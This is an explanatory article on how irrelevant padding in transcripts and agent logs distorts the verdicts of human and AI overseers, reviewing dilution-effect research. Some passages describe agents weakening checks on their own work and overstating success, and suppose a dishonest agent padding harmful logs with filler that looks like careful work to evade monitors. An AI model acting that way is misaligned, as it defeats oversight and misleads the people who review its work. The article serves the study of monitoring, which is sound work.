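# How irrelevant material affects the judgments of human and AI overseers

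## What overseers judge and what counts as irrelevant

Developers of AI systems need overseers, which are people or other AI models that check what those systems say and do. An overseer usually reads a transcript, the written record of a debate, a conversation or a series of actions, rather than watching the system at work. A typical transcript contains much that has no bearing on the verdict, such as repeated points, pleasantries, routine commands and long explanations of things nobody disputes. A perfect reasoner would ignore this material. Whether real overseers ignore it matters because companies train AI systems on overseers' verdicts and also use the verdicts to decide which actions of an AI agent (a system that runs programs, edits files or sends messages on its own) need a closer look.

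### A debate and an action log

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as a game in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. In their example, the judge is choosing a holiday, and one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and Bali wins. Without the debate, the judge might not have thought of either fact. Irving and Askell hope that the most convincing arguments are also truthful, but they suspect that this depends on the judge, and that debate would extend the abilities of a good judge and amplify the biases of a poor one.

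Experimenters usually keep debates short. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026), two language models accused different suspects in a detective story. Judges who had not read the story read six turns of debate and then named the culprit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026), each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards, so non-experts can learn something from about 600 words of argument.

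Overseers also judge records of an AI agent's actions. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how leading AI companies check the agents that work inside them. A separate AI model, the monitor, reads transcripts after the agent has acted and flags suspicious ones. People then examine the flagged transcripts and decide what to do. Suppose an agent repairing an online shop's payment page makes 110 tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a file or running a test, and the 74th copies the shop's passwords to an outside address. The monitor should flag that transcript, even though the other 109 calls are ordinary repair work.

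Records of that length are common. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions of real developers working with coding agents. The sessions average about 110 tool calls and 640 logged events. More than 45% of the calls are terminal commands, mostly to manage files and versions of the code, and much of the rest is reading, editing and searching. Agents explore the code before they change anything, and the log records what they looked at. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which uses a smaller release of the same data, counts about 460 transcript turns per session, of which only 61 are tool calls. At the extreme, one run in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, took more than 1,000 steps.

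Most agent activity is harmless. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude rate nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. The vast majority were rated low-risk, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic also notes that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which gives overseers more reason to read records afterwards. Those records do sometimes show serious misconduct. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents weakening the checks on their own work in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions, and severe overstatement of success in 1.8%. An overseer looking for one of these problems would read about fifty sessions, on average, to find a severe case.

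*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that an auditor will struggle to keep paying attention when nearly all the data is fine. It also lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of systematic error in human ratings. Systematic error is especially dangerous in training because random errors tend to cancel out across many raters, while a shared bias remains and a model trained on the ratings learns to satisfy it. AISI proposes to test remedies such as weighting raters by their confidence, pooling their answers and giving them more time. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues also count biased judgement and limited attention among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

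### The test of relevance

"Irrelevant" has to mean something stricter here than dull or off the subject. Take two hypotheses about a transcript: the agent did something harmful, or it did not. The likelihood ratio of any item in the transcript is

likelihood ratio = P(item, if harmful) ÷ P(item, if not harmful).

An item with a ratio above 1 is evidence of harm, and one with a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. Both are diagnostic. An item that is equally likely either way has a ratio of exactly 1 and is irrelevant, or nondiagnostic. Bayes' rule says what a rational overseer does with the ratio:

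odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an overseer initially assigns a 10% probability to harm, which is odds of 1 to 9. It then reads one item with a likelihood ratio of 18. The odds become 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, and the probability rises to 67%. If it then reads fifty items with a ratio of 1, it multiplies the odds by 1 each time, and the probability stays at 67%. Irrelevant material of any kind should leave an overseer's judgment unchanged, however much of it there is.

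Nearly irrelevant material, however, can add up to strong evidence. Fifty independent items with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 each would multiply the odds by about 0.005 and lower the 67% to 1%. An overseer who grows less suspicious while reading a long, clean record may therefore be right to do so, provided that harmful agents produce such records less often than harmless ones.

Relevance also depends on the question and on what the overseer already knows. An agent's running the tests may be good evidence that it was careful, but it is no evidence about theft if a thief would have run them too. When a debater repeats a point the judge has already taken in, the repetition has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Including an item can also be informative even when its content is not. If dishonest agents padded their records twice as often as honest ones, the presence of padding would have a likelihood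 ratio of 2 in favor of dishonesty.

Some experimenters state the standard in their instructions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training on feedback from AI judges, the prompt tells the judge to decide only on the correctness of the original solution and to ignore persuasive language. Such an instruction does not guarantee that the judge will comply. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, point out that irrelevant alternatives shift people's preferences between options, and that researchers have rarely applied such findings to the rating of free text. AISI asks for experiments on how small changes to the input affect human judges in oversight protocols, and knows of no earlier work on this. Adding a paragraph with a ratio of 1 is about as clean a change as one could make, because it should not affect the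 judgment at all.

### Weighing a case and searching a record

Overseers face two kinds of question, and harmless material plays a different role in each. One kind, such as "Which side is right?", calls for an overall judgment. In a detective story, for example, the judge has to weigh the footprints that implicate the gardener against his alibi.

"Does any step do harm?" calls for a search, and one bad step settles it. If the steps are independent and step *i* is harmful with probability *p*ᵢ, then the chance that the record contains harm is

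1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

Suppose the overseer of the payment-page agent thinks there is a 67% chance that the 74th call is theft and no chance that any other call is. The chance that the record contains a theft is then 67%, and a thousand more harmless calls would not lower it. An overseer who averaged over the 110 calls would get 0.6%. Only information about the suspicious call itself can properly clear the agent, such as a message in which the shop's owner asks for a backup at that address.

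Some debates, like action logs, require the judge to search for a fault. In a debate over whether a proof is correct, the judge must look for a false step, because a single one makes the proof invalid. Searching is hardest when the fault is something missing. Transluce found omissions difficult to spot because the judge had to check the entire transcript.

### Four kinds of damage

Padding, meaning irrelevant material that lengthens a transcript, could spoil a verdict in several ways. It may draw judgments toward the middle, so that an overseer who would have put the chance of harm at 90% puts it at 70%. Psychologists call this the dilution effect when it happens in people. Padding may also make the overseer worse at telling good transcripts from bad ones. It may cause the overseer to miss the evidence entirely, so that the 74th call has no effect on the verdict. Or it may lead the overseer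 to favour whichever side wrote more.

These can occur together, and overlooked evidence is one cause of poor separation. It is still necessary to distinguish them, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The invented scores below show the difference between a pull toward the middle and poorer separation. An overseer rates six transcripts for suspicion from 0 to 100 and flags any that score 70 or more.

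| Transcript | No padding | Uniform pull toward 50 | Poorer separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Harmful B | 80 | 65 | 55 |
| Harmful C | 70 | 60 | 35 |
| Sound D | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Sound E | 20 | 35 | 45 |
| Sound F | 10 | 30 | 30 |

Without padding, the overseer flags all three harmful transcripts and no sound ones. After the uniform pull, which moves every score halfway to 50, it flags only A. The six transcripts stay in the same order, so lowering the threshold to 50 restores the perfect result. In the last column the overseer also flags only A, but no threshold gives a perfect result. At 50 it catches A and B but wrongly flags D, and at 35 it catches all three harmful transcripts but wrongly flags D and E.

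Real confidence scores behave much the same way. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the confidence of AI models reveals which of their answers are wrong. It used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guesswork. Two models' stated confidence reached 0.73 and 0.68. Rescaling the scores brought them closer to how often the answers were right, but did not necessarily make them better at picking out errors. In the table, the AUROC for separating harmful from sound is 1 in the first two columns and 0.67 in the last.

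Changing the threshold fixes the problem only if irrelevant material pulls every record's score in the same way. If an agent pads only its harmful records, one of them might drop from 70 to 52 while an unpadded sound record stays at 55, so the harmful record wrongly scores below the sound one. A debate judge choosing between two answers is better protected, at least against this kind of error, because moving a probability part of the way to 50% makes the judge less sure but never changes the winner.

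### Measuring an overseer's accuracy

Two rates describe how well an overseer tells bad cases from sound ones. The catch rate is the share of bad cases it flags or rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound cases it flags or rejects. Informedness is the catch rate minus the false rejection rate. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for chance.

The catch rate means little alone, since an overseer can reach 100% by flagging everything. Its false rejection rate is then also 100% and its informedness is 0. In a less extreme case, 20 of 1,000 transcripts are harmful. A monitor that flags 90% of the harmful transcripts and 50% of the sound ones catches 18 and raises 490 false alarms. A second monitor, with rates of 80% and 5%, catches 16 and raises 49. The first has the higher catch rate, but the second has the higher informedness, at 0.75 compared with 0.40, and the people who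 have to read the flagged transcripts would presumably prefer it. Even with the second monitor, about three flags in four are false, because harmful transcripts are so rare.

Plain accuracy is also a poor guide, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 98% of those transcripts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) avoid accuracy because it would reward judges that default to one verdict. They compared debate with a set-up in which a single AI system defends its own answer unopposed. Debate helped in three of their five pairings of models. In those three, judges endorsed wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often with debate, and rejected right answers about as often as they did without it. Elasky and colleagues consider endorsing a wrong answer the worse error in training, because it teaches the model that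 flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate can also rise or fall together. Shi and colleagues found that human raters given AI assistance recognised fewer unsafe plans but judged safe plans more accurately. The raters recognised 81.2% of unsafe plans with one kind of assistance and 84.9% with the other, compared with 89.7% without help. The catch rate alone would not show the improvement on safe plans.

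Every catch rate depends on which bad cases were included in the test. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. Outsiders learn little from this result if employees notice only the obvious cases, as GovAI has objected.

Informedness also has a weakness in experiments with padding. If an experimenter records only flags at one threshold, it does not distinguish a more hesitant overseer from a more confused one. At the fixed threshold of 70, the overseer in both padded columns of the table catches one harmful transcript in three and rejects no sound ones, so informedness falls from 1 to 0.33. Lowering the threshold to 50 restores informedness to 1 in the column with the uniform pull, where the overseer is only more hesitant, but leaves it at 0.33 in the other, where the overseer is more confused.

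## How people average irrelevant details into a judgment

In 1975 the psychologist James Shanteau asked people which of two boxes an experimenter was drawing beads from. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and the other held the reverse. The experimenter put each bead back after drawing it, and after every two beads asked for the probability that the beads came from the mostly white box. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) gives the results for one sequence: white, white, white, red, white, red.

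A white bead is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33, times as likely to come from the mostly white box as from the other box, so two white beads turn even odds into odds of 5.44 to 1, a probability of 84.5%. A white bead and a red one together have a likelihood ratio of (0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7), or 1. The last four beads, which form two such pairs, therefore give no evidence about which box was chosen, and the probability should stay at 84.5%. The participants' mean judgment was already too low after the first pair, at 69.3%, and it fell to 64.0% after the second and 60.6% after the third.

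### Adding and averaging

Bayes' rule multiplies odds, which is the same as adding their logarithms. Each white bead adds 0.85 to the log odds and each red bead subtracts 0.85, so a mixed pair adds zero and leaves the total unchanged. Shanteau proposed that people average the evidence instead of adding it, in which case the zero pulls the result toward zero.

Lopes (1981), in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, sets out the rule:

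judgment = *w*₀*s*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ.

Each *s* is the value a person gives to one item of evidence, and each *w* is that item's weight. The weights sum to 1, so any new item reduces the weight of the others. The first term, *w*₀*s*₀, represents the person's neutral opinion before seeing any evidence. It explains the low start, because the neutral opinion of 50% still has some weight even after two white beads.

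Shanteau's numbers allow a simple check of the rule. Let the starting opinion have a value of 50 and a relative weight of *a*. Let every pair of beads have a relative weight of 1, with a value of *v* for the white pair and 50 for a mixed pair. Dividing by the total weight makes the weights sum to 1, and the first two means then give

(50*a* + *v*) ÷ (*a* + 1) = 69.3

(50*a* + *v* + 50) ÷ (*a* + 2) = 64.0.

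The solution is *a* ≈ 1.64 and *v* ≈ 101. With those values the rule predicts 61.0% for the third judgment, close to the 60.6% that participants gave.

| Beads seen | Bayes' rule | Mean judgment | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 84.5% | 69.3% | 69.3% (fitted) |
| 3 white, 1 red | 84.5% | 64.0% | 64.0% (fitted) |
| 4 white, 2 red | 84.5% | 60.6% | 61.0% (predicted) |

The value of 101, though a little odd for a percentage, is very near 100, the percentage of white beads in the first pair. This fits a finding Lopes reports from several earlier studies. When people are asked how probable it is that a sample came from a given source, they often answer with something closer to the make-up of the source, as if asked "How white is the box?"

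If the weights stayed the same, fifty mixed pairs would bring the judgment down to 51%. Shanteau's sequence contained only two such pairs, and people might well stop giving them weight long before the fiftieth. But an overseer who kept averaging would be almost undecided by the end of a long record, whatever it contained.

### One adjustment at a time

Lopes suggests that people take in items one at a time, moving their current opinion part of the way toward each new item. The result looks like an average because each new opinion lies between the old one and the new evidence, but she doubts that anyone computes an average in their head.

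This account predicts that people will become less confident in a conclusion when weak support for it follows strong support, which is hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. Lopes tested this by asking students to play a machinist who inspects samples of ten parts. In one of her two experiments, with 39 students, the machine was producing either 75% oversized parts or 75% undersized ones. The students saw one sample, rated their belief, saw a second sample from the same machine and revised the rating.

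Suppose the first sample has nine large parts and one small, and the second has six large and four small. The second sample is still nine times more likely if the machine is cutting too large than otherwise, so confidence that it is cutting too large should rise. But when each sample came first, the students gave a mean rating of 0.91 to a nine-to-one sample and 0.67 to a six-to-four sample. Someone who starts at 0.91 and adjusts toward 0.67 becomes less confident. For pairs like this, the students revised in the right direction 25% of the time when the stronger sample came first and 92% of the time when the weaker one did. In Lopes's other experiment, with 41 students and a different pair of hypotheses, the corresponding figures were 29% to 35% and 86% to 92%.

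The order of the samples also affected the final rating in another way. When one sample had one large part in ten and the other had eight, the final rating for "too large" was 0.59 if the mostly large sample came second and 0.28 if it came first. Together, the samples contain 9 large parts and 11 small ones, so the right answer is 0.10 in either order. Lopes suggests that once people have formed an opinion from a sample, they adjust that opinion and do not go back to compare the samples. An overseer who read a log this way would be swayed most by the end of it, and padding placed after a suspicious action would distort the judgment more than the same padding placed before it.

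Asking people for averages can also make their judgments more accurate. Lopes describes a 1977 study in which Eils, Seaver and Edwards asked one group for their total certainty across several samples and another for their average certainty per sample, then converted both into odds. The odds from the averages were slightly too extreme, but closer to correct than the odds from the totals. People seem to be better at judging an average than the total that Bayes' rule requires.

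### Students, suspects and products

In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley studied the same question using judgments about people instead of beads. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, describe the best-known task from this line of work. Participants predicted the grade average of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Participants who knew only this made strong predictions. When they also learned irrelevant details, such as how many plants the student kept, their predictions moved toward the middle, sometimes dramatically.

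We can calculate which information is irrelevant in the bead task, but someone has to judge which details are irrelevant in a description of a student, and a critic can always argue that plants or tennis do say something about grades. Tetlock and Boettger took unusual care over this in their version of the task. They kept a detail only if at least 80% of 45 student raters called it useless for predicting grades, and 15 more students confirmed that the details were still useless when read together. The most important precaution was to have another 40 students check that the details did not suggest an average student. Details that did would be evidence, and moving the prediction toward the middle would be the correct response to them. These checks establish what students believe about tennis and grades, and those beliefs could be wrong.

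Nisbett and his colleagues thought people predict by resemblance rather than averaging, judging how well the person matches their picture of the outcome. As Tetlock and Boettger put it, resemblance grows with the features the two share and shrinks with the features only one has. A student who studies three hours a week is a good match for the picture of someone with poor grades, but a worse match if the student also plays tennis and keeps houseplants. Manoel (2010), in *The Dilution Effect*, a master's project that reviews the explanations, gives an example from the 1981 paper in which participants found a man with a drinking problem closer to their idea of a child abuser than a man with a drinking problem and two missing fingers.

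The averaging explanation predicts that any neutral detail will weaken a judgment, while the resemblance explanation predicts that a neutral detail typical of the category will leave the judgment unchanged or even strengthen it. Peters and Rothbart tested this in two experiments, reported in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, and their results supported the resemblance explanation. Neutral details diluted predictions when they made the person a worse fit for the category, and more typical details could eliminate or reverse the effect.

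*Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability* also reports an effect in the reverse direction. Doctors in training read case descriptions with or without information that did not help distinguish between diagnoses. The extra information multiplied the odds that they would diagnose the target condition by 2.83 (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 6.15). The interval is wide, but even its lower end is an increase that simple averaging toward the middle does not predict.

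This means that padding may not always make an agent look better to an overseer. Suppose a log is full of commands that the overseer associates with hackers, although honest engineers type them just as often. The commands have a likelihood ratio of 1, but an overseer who judged by resemblance would still become more suspicious. A dishonest agent would want filler that looks like the work of a careful engineer.

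Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002), in *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, found dilution among people judging whether a product would deliver a benefit they wanted. Irrelevant product information weakened their belief that it would, even after they had acknowledged the information's irrelevance. In Manoel's summary of the explanation that Meyvis and Janiszewski prefer, a shopper looking for signs that a toothpaste fights cavities sorts each fact into "confirms it" or "does not confirm it". An irrelevant fact goes into the second category and counts against the toothpaste, although it is not evidence that the toothpaste fails. A monitor searching a log for signs of harm might likewise count each routine command against its suspicion because the command does not confirm it. Labelling the routine commands as irrelevant would not necessarily help, since Meyvis and Janiszewski's participants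 already knew that the product information was irrelevant.

### Dilution without words

In any experiment that uses verbal descriptions, participants may reasonably assume that nobody would mention a detail such as tennis unless it mattered. Their use of the detail would then reflect ordinary cooperation in conversation rather than poor statistical reasoning. Hotaling and colleagues avoided this problem by using faces.

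Nineteen students saw blended photographs of two men, introduced as the heads of the Jones and Smith families, and judged which man each blend resembled more. The top and bottom halves were blended separately, so that each could give weak, medium or strong evidence for a family. Some faces appeared normally, others had one half shifted sideways, and on some trials the students saw only half a face. The weaker half was always relevant because it favoured the same family as the stronger half, so adding it should have produced more right answers.

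The students did worse with shifted faces that paired a strong half with a weak one than with the strong half alone. They did better with normal faces that had two weak halves than with either half alone. The differences were modest. On average across all the pairings, the second half raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points for normal faces and lowered it by 1.9 points for shifted ones. Hotaling and colleagues chose the comparison that showed dilution most clearly (an effect of 0.6 standard deviations) after seeing the data, so it deserves less trust than a planned test.

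Neither simple rule can produce both results, because a judge who always combined the halves by Bayes' rule would never do worse with two than with one, while a judge who always averaged them would never do better with two than with the stronger half alone.

Hotaling and colleagues propose instead that people decide by taking repeated samples. In their model, the judge starts midway between two finish lines, one for Jones and one for Smith. At each moment the judge glances at the top half of the face, the bottom half or occasionally the whole face, and takes a step toward one of the lines. In the version that best fits the data, a glance at a strong half leads to a step in the right direction 64% of the time, and a glance at a weak half 54% of the time. A judge who switches between the two steps in the right direction 59% of the time. When a glance takes in the whole face, the judge combines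 the halves by Bayes' rule, which raises the figure to 68%. The model fits best if 30% of glances at normal faces take in the whole face and none of the glances at shifted faces do.

The small differences between those percentages add up over many steps. In the fitted model, where the finish lines are 6.76 steps away, the judge picks the right family 98% of the time from a strong half alone and 92% of the time from a shifted face with one strong and one weak half. The judge in this model averages without intending to, because looking at the weak half takes attention away from the strong one. The exact shares of glances are less certain than this general idea. An earlier analysis that included upside-down faces, *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2013), put whole-face glances at 63% for normal faces and 37% for shifted ones.

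The model implies that padding a record with irrelevant material could leave an overseer worse at telling good records from bad ones, unless the overseer spends far longer on each. Suppose a glance at irrelevant material is equally likely to lead to a step in either direction. If half the judge's glances fall on such material and the other half on strong evidence, accuracy drops from 98% to 87%. If nine glances in ten fall on it, accuracy drops to 59%, not much better than chance. The judge could then get back to 98% by moving the finish lines ten times further away, but would need about a hundred times as many glances. This extrapolates well beyond 19 students looking at faces, and a judge who recognised irrelevant material and took no step after seeing it would avoid the problem.

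Kohl, Sauer and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of non-diagnostic information on confidence and decision making*, found a loss of this kind in a visual task. Their 47 participants watched a flickering grid and said whether it contained more blue or more orange pixels. White pixels, which had no bearing on the answer, made up none of the grid, a sixth, a third or a half. For one group, the white pixels were added to 529 coloured ones, making the grid larger, and for the other they replaced coloured pixels. As the share of white rose, participants became less confident and less accurate. The accuracy measure separates the ability to tell the colours apart from a general leaning toward one of them, so greater caution alone does not explain the drop in accuracy.

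Kohl and colleagues were testing a theory in which the mind keeps three running counts, for blue, for orange and for neither. The first count to fill up decides the response, and if that is the "neither" count, the person guesses. On this theory, irrelevant material takes up time and also adds to the "neither" count, which can end the search before the count for either color is full.

### How well the effect holds up

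In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) repeated the grade task with 796 participants and found no evidence of dilution. Each participant received information that pointed to a high or a low grade average, either alone or with irrelevant details, such as that the student described himself as cheerful. The researchers registered their plan in advance and varied the materials so that the result would not depend on one particular description.

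This is a strong result. If half of the participants saw the irrelevant details, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists regard as small. Older experiments were far less sensitive. Tetlock and Boettger had ten students in each condition, and even a comparison of 20 people with 20 others has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations. Small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it, and journals are more likely to publish them than those that find nothing. Dilution in grade predictions is probably either absent or much smaller than the early papers implied.

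*The Moral Dilution Effect* (McHugh and Igou, 2025) reports four studies in which a total of 2,535 participants read about people who had behaved well or badly. Irrelevant details made judgments of both less extreme, and the effect was more robust for people who had behaved badly. McHugh and Igou tested and rejected the explanation that everyday details make a wrongdoer seem more human and so win some sympathy. They had predicted dilution because they reasoned, as in the resemblance account, that an odd detail makes someone a poorer match for the category of bad person.

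Nobody has run the two tasks side by side, so we can only guess why dilution would appear in judgments of character and not in predictions of grades. A figure such as 31 hours of study points fairly directly to a grade, and people may keep relying on it however much else they read. Judging how bad a person is involves no such figure and depends more on an overall impression. If that is the reason, a monitor rating how suspicious an agent looks on a scale from 0 to 100 has more in common with McHugh and Igou's participants than with Highhouse's. There appears to be no meta-analysis that estimates how large the effect is across tasks, or how much of it is due to small samples and selective publication.

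Auditors are perhaps the closest human equivalent to the overseers of AI agents, since they search for fraud in large amounts of mostly innocent material. *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen et al., 2017) found that irrelevant evidence diluted auditors' judgments of fraud risk, but less so when they answered with a frequency instead of a probability. Experience may help too. Manoel describes a 1999 study by Shelton in which irrelevant financial information affected auditors with less than three years in the job but did not seem to affect more experienced ones.

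*The Impact of Nondiagnostic Information on Selection Decision Making* (Dalal, Sassaman and Zhu, 2020) reports that 70% of those who make hiring decisions look candidates up on social networks, where most of what they find has nothing to do with the job. Using irrelevant information to screen people out leads employers to reject good candidates, while using it to choose among finalists leads them to hire poor ones. The paper also cites evidence that people grow more confident in their accuracy as irrelevant information piles up, although their accuracy does not improve. People can apparently make milder predictions and be surer of them, so an overseer may be confident even when padding has affected the verdict.

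Dalal and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that participants who knew only a student's study hours made more accurate predictions than those who also read irrelevant details. The student in these experiments is invented and has no true grade average, so nobody can say whether the first group's more extreme predictions were closer than the second group's.

Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, tested the dilution effect using a task with objectively correct answers. In five experiments, as in earlier studies, participants judged diagnostic evidence to be stronger on its own than when something irrelevant was added. But they were fairly accurate about the mixed evidence and overrated the diagnostic evidence on its own. Sanborn and colleagues think that people who see a single clue notice that something is missing and imagine that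 it would point the same way. An irrelevant item would fill that gap and stop them from imagining the rest.

Shanteau's participants made the opposite error. They started at 69.3% when the correct answer was 84.5%, so each neutral pair made their estimates less accurate. What an overseer should be shown therefore depends on which group of participants it resembles. Showing a suspicious action without the rest of its log would protect an overseer who averages. An overseer who fills in what is missing might take the same excerpt as stronger evidence of wrongdoing than it is, and would judge it better with the dull commands left in.

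## Why people treat irrelevant details as relevant

People assume that nobody would mention a student's tennis unless it mattered because of a norm that the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975. In ordinary conversation, speakers try to say only what is relevant, and listeners expect them to. Tetlock and Boettger point out that participants in a dilution experiment have good reason to expect this too. The experimenter chose to mention the tennis, so a good Bayesian would start out thinking that it probably matters.

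On this account, participants reason well enough about the evidence and are wrong only about the experimenter, who added the tennis to see what effect it would have. But participants who decide that tennis must matter still have to decide whether it suggests good or bad grades. If half took it as a sign of good grades and half as a sign of bad ones, their predictions would vary more but the average would stay the same. So the norm can explain why an irrelevant detail gets any weight, but it can't explain by itself why dilution moves the average toward the middle. Participants might treat a clue they cannot interpret as the mark of an ordinary student and average it in with the rest. *The dilution effect: Conversational basis and witness reliability* (Madsen, Hahn and Vorms, 2017) raises another possibility, that participants lose some trust in all the evidence because part of it makes no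 sense to them.

How much of dilution comes from the norm matters for oversight because only some of what an overseer reads comes from someone who chose what to say. A debater chooses every sentence and an agent chooses what goes into its final report, but a log of tool calls lists whatever the agent did. If the norm were the only cause, padding would weaken judgments of debates and reports but have little effect on people who read a raw log and knew how logs are made. If people average all the information they read, padding would affect all three.

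### Telling people that some details may not matter

Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, tested whether dilution goes away when the norm is cancelled. They gave participants favorable or unfavorable information about a product, with or without irrelevant facts, and warned half of them beforehand that some of the information might not be relevant to the task. Dilution appeared only among participants who had not been warned. Igou and Bless concluded that the norm accounts for part of the effect. A one-sentence warning would be an easy remedy if it worked reliably.

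In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Kemmelmeier (2004) ran three experiments with 259 participants and found that instructing them to tell relevant from irrelevant information did not reduce dilution. The effect disappeared only when participants removed the irrelevant items before judging. As with Meyvis and Janiszewski's shoppers, calling an item irrelevant apparently did not stop it from influencing people's judgments.

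*Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (Kemmelmeier, 2007) challenged the conversational account. Its reanalysis of Igou and Bless's data found at most weak support for their conclusion, and a new experiment with 224 people and a meta-analysis of the available studies found none. In the experiment, only people with a high personal need for structure, roughly a liking for order and clear answers, showed dilution. Igou (2007), in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect*, defended the original study and pointed to limits in the need-for-structure explanation. Kemmelmeier replied the same year and dismissed most of the objections.

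The personality result comes from one experiment, so it is probably weak evidence. The experiments with beads, faces and coloured pixels seem harder to explain with the conversational account, since they contain no remarks to interpret. The norm may well add to dilution when someone is talking, but it cannot be the only cause.

Madsen, Hahn and Vorms set their task in a courtroom to try to keep participants from treating the details as something the experimenter was telling them. The 185 participants read about a man accused of a fatal assault in Paris and rated the probability that he did it. Some then learned only that he had repeatedly threatened the victim. Others also learned that he walked with long strides and liked brightly coloured clothes. When the new facts came without a named source, the threats alone raised the average rating by 9.3 percentage points, and the threats with the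 trivia raised it by 4.8. When witnesses supplied the facts, the threats alone raised it by 7.4 points, and the threats with the trivia lowered it by 1.4.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that dilution does not depend on conversation. Their design does not fully support this conclusion, because people also expect evidence at a trial to be relevant. A juror might wonder why someone called the witness who talked about the clothes. Several participants in a second study reasoned this way when asked how a jury would react. One thought the prosecution would lose credibility by calling a witness with nothing of substance to say.

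The second study also varied which witness gave which evidence. When a trustworthy social worker reported the threats and an unstable drug user supplied the trivia, participants expected the trivia to lower the jury's belief in guilt from 72% to 64%. With the witnesses swapped, the trivia made no significant difference, but the drug user's report of the threats had not raised belief in guilt, so there was nothing to dilute. The result is therefore little evidence for Madsen and colleagues' suggestion that irrelevant details from a reliable source do not dilute.

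The participant's remark about the prosecution also applies to AI debate. A debater with a strong argument has little reason to spend its turns on trivia, so a judge may be justified in treating trivia as evidence about the debater, rather than about the question, and marking the debater down for it.

### Making people justify their verdicts

Psychologists had found that requiring people to explain their judgments helps with several biases other than dilution, so it seems a natural safeguard for overseers too. People who expect to justify their views are less influenced by first impressions, for instance, and have more realistic confidence in their predictions. But Tetlock and Boettger suspected that requiring an explanation would make dilution worse, because it encourages people to consider more information.

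They gave 160 students two scenarios. One was the grade task, about a student called Robert, and the other asked how likely it was that David, a psychotherapy patient, was a child abuser. Some students learned that David had violent sexual fantasies and a serious drinking problem, while others learned that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a school. In each scenario, one group received only the relevant facts, which for Robert were his study hours. Another group also received irrelevant facts, such as details about Robert's tennis or David's skiing injury. The remaining groups received further evidence that supported either the same conclusion as the first facts or the opposite one.

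Before reading anything, half the students heard that their answers would be confidential and that even the experimenter could not trace them. The other half heard that researchers would interview them afterwards about how they had used the information, and signed a form allowing the interview to be taped. All the students then had five minutes to write down their thoughts before making a prediction.

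The table gives the average distance of the predictions from the midpoint, which was a grade average of 3.0 for Robert and a rating of 6 out of 11 for David. A larger number means a stronger prediction.

| Information | Grades, confidential | Grades, accountable | Abuse, confidential | Abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Plus irrelevant details | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
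| Plus contrary evidence | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Plus supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant details weakened the grade predictions of students whose answers were confidential by 45% and their abuse ratings by 38%. For accountable students, the reduction was 82% in both scenarios. These students reacted to tennis and skiing injuries almost as strongly as other accountable students reacted to real evidence on the other side.

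The other rows of the table show that accountable students gave predictions at least as strong as everyone else's when they had only the diagnostic facts, and stronger ones when they had extra supporting evidence. So they were probably not just playing safe by choosing middling answers that are easy to defend.

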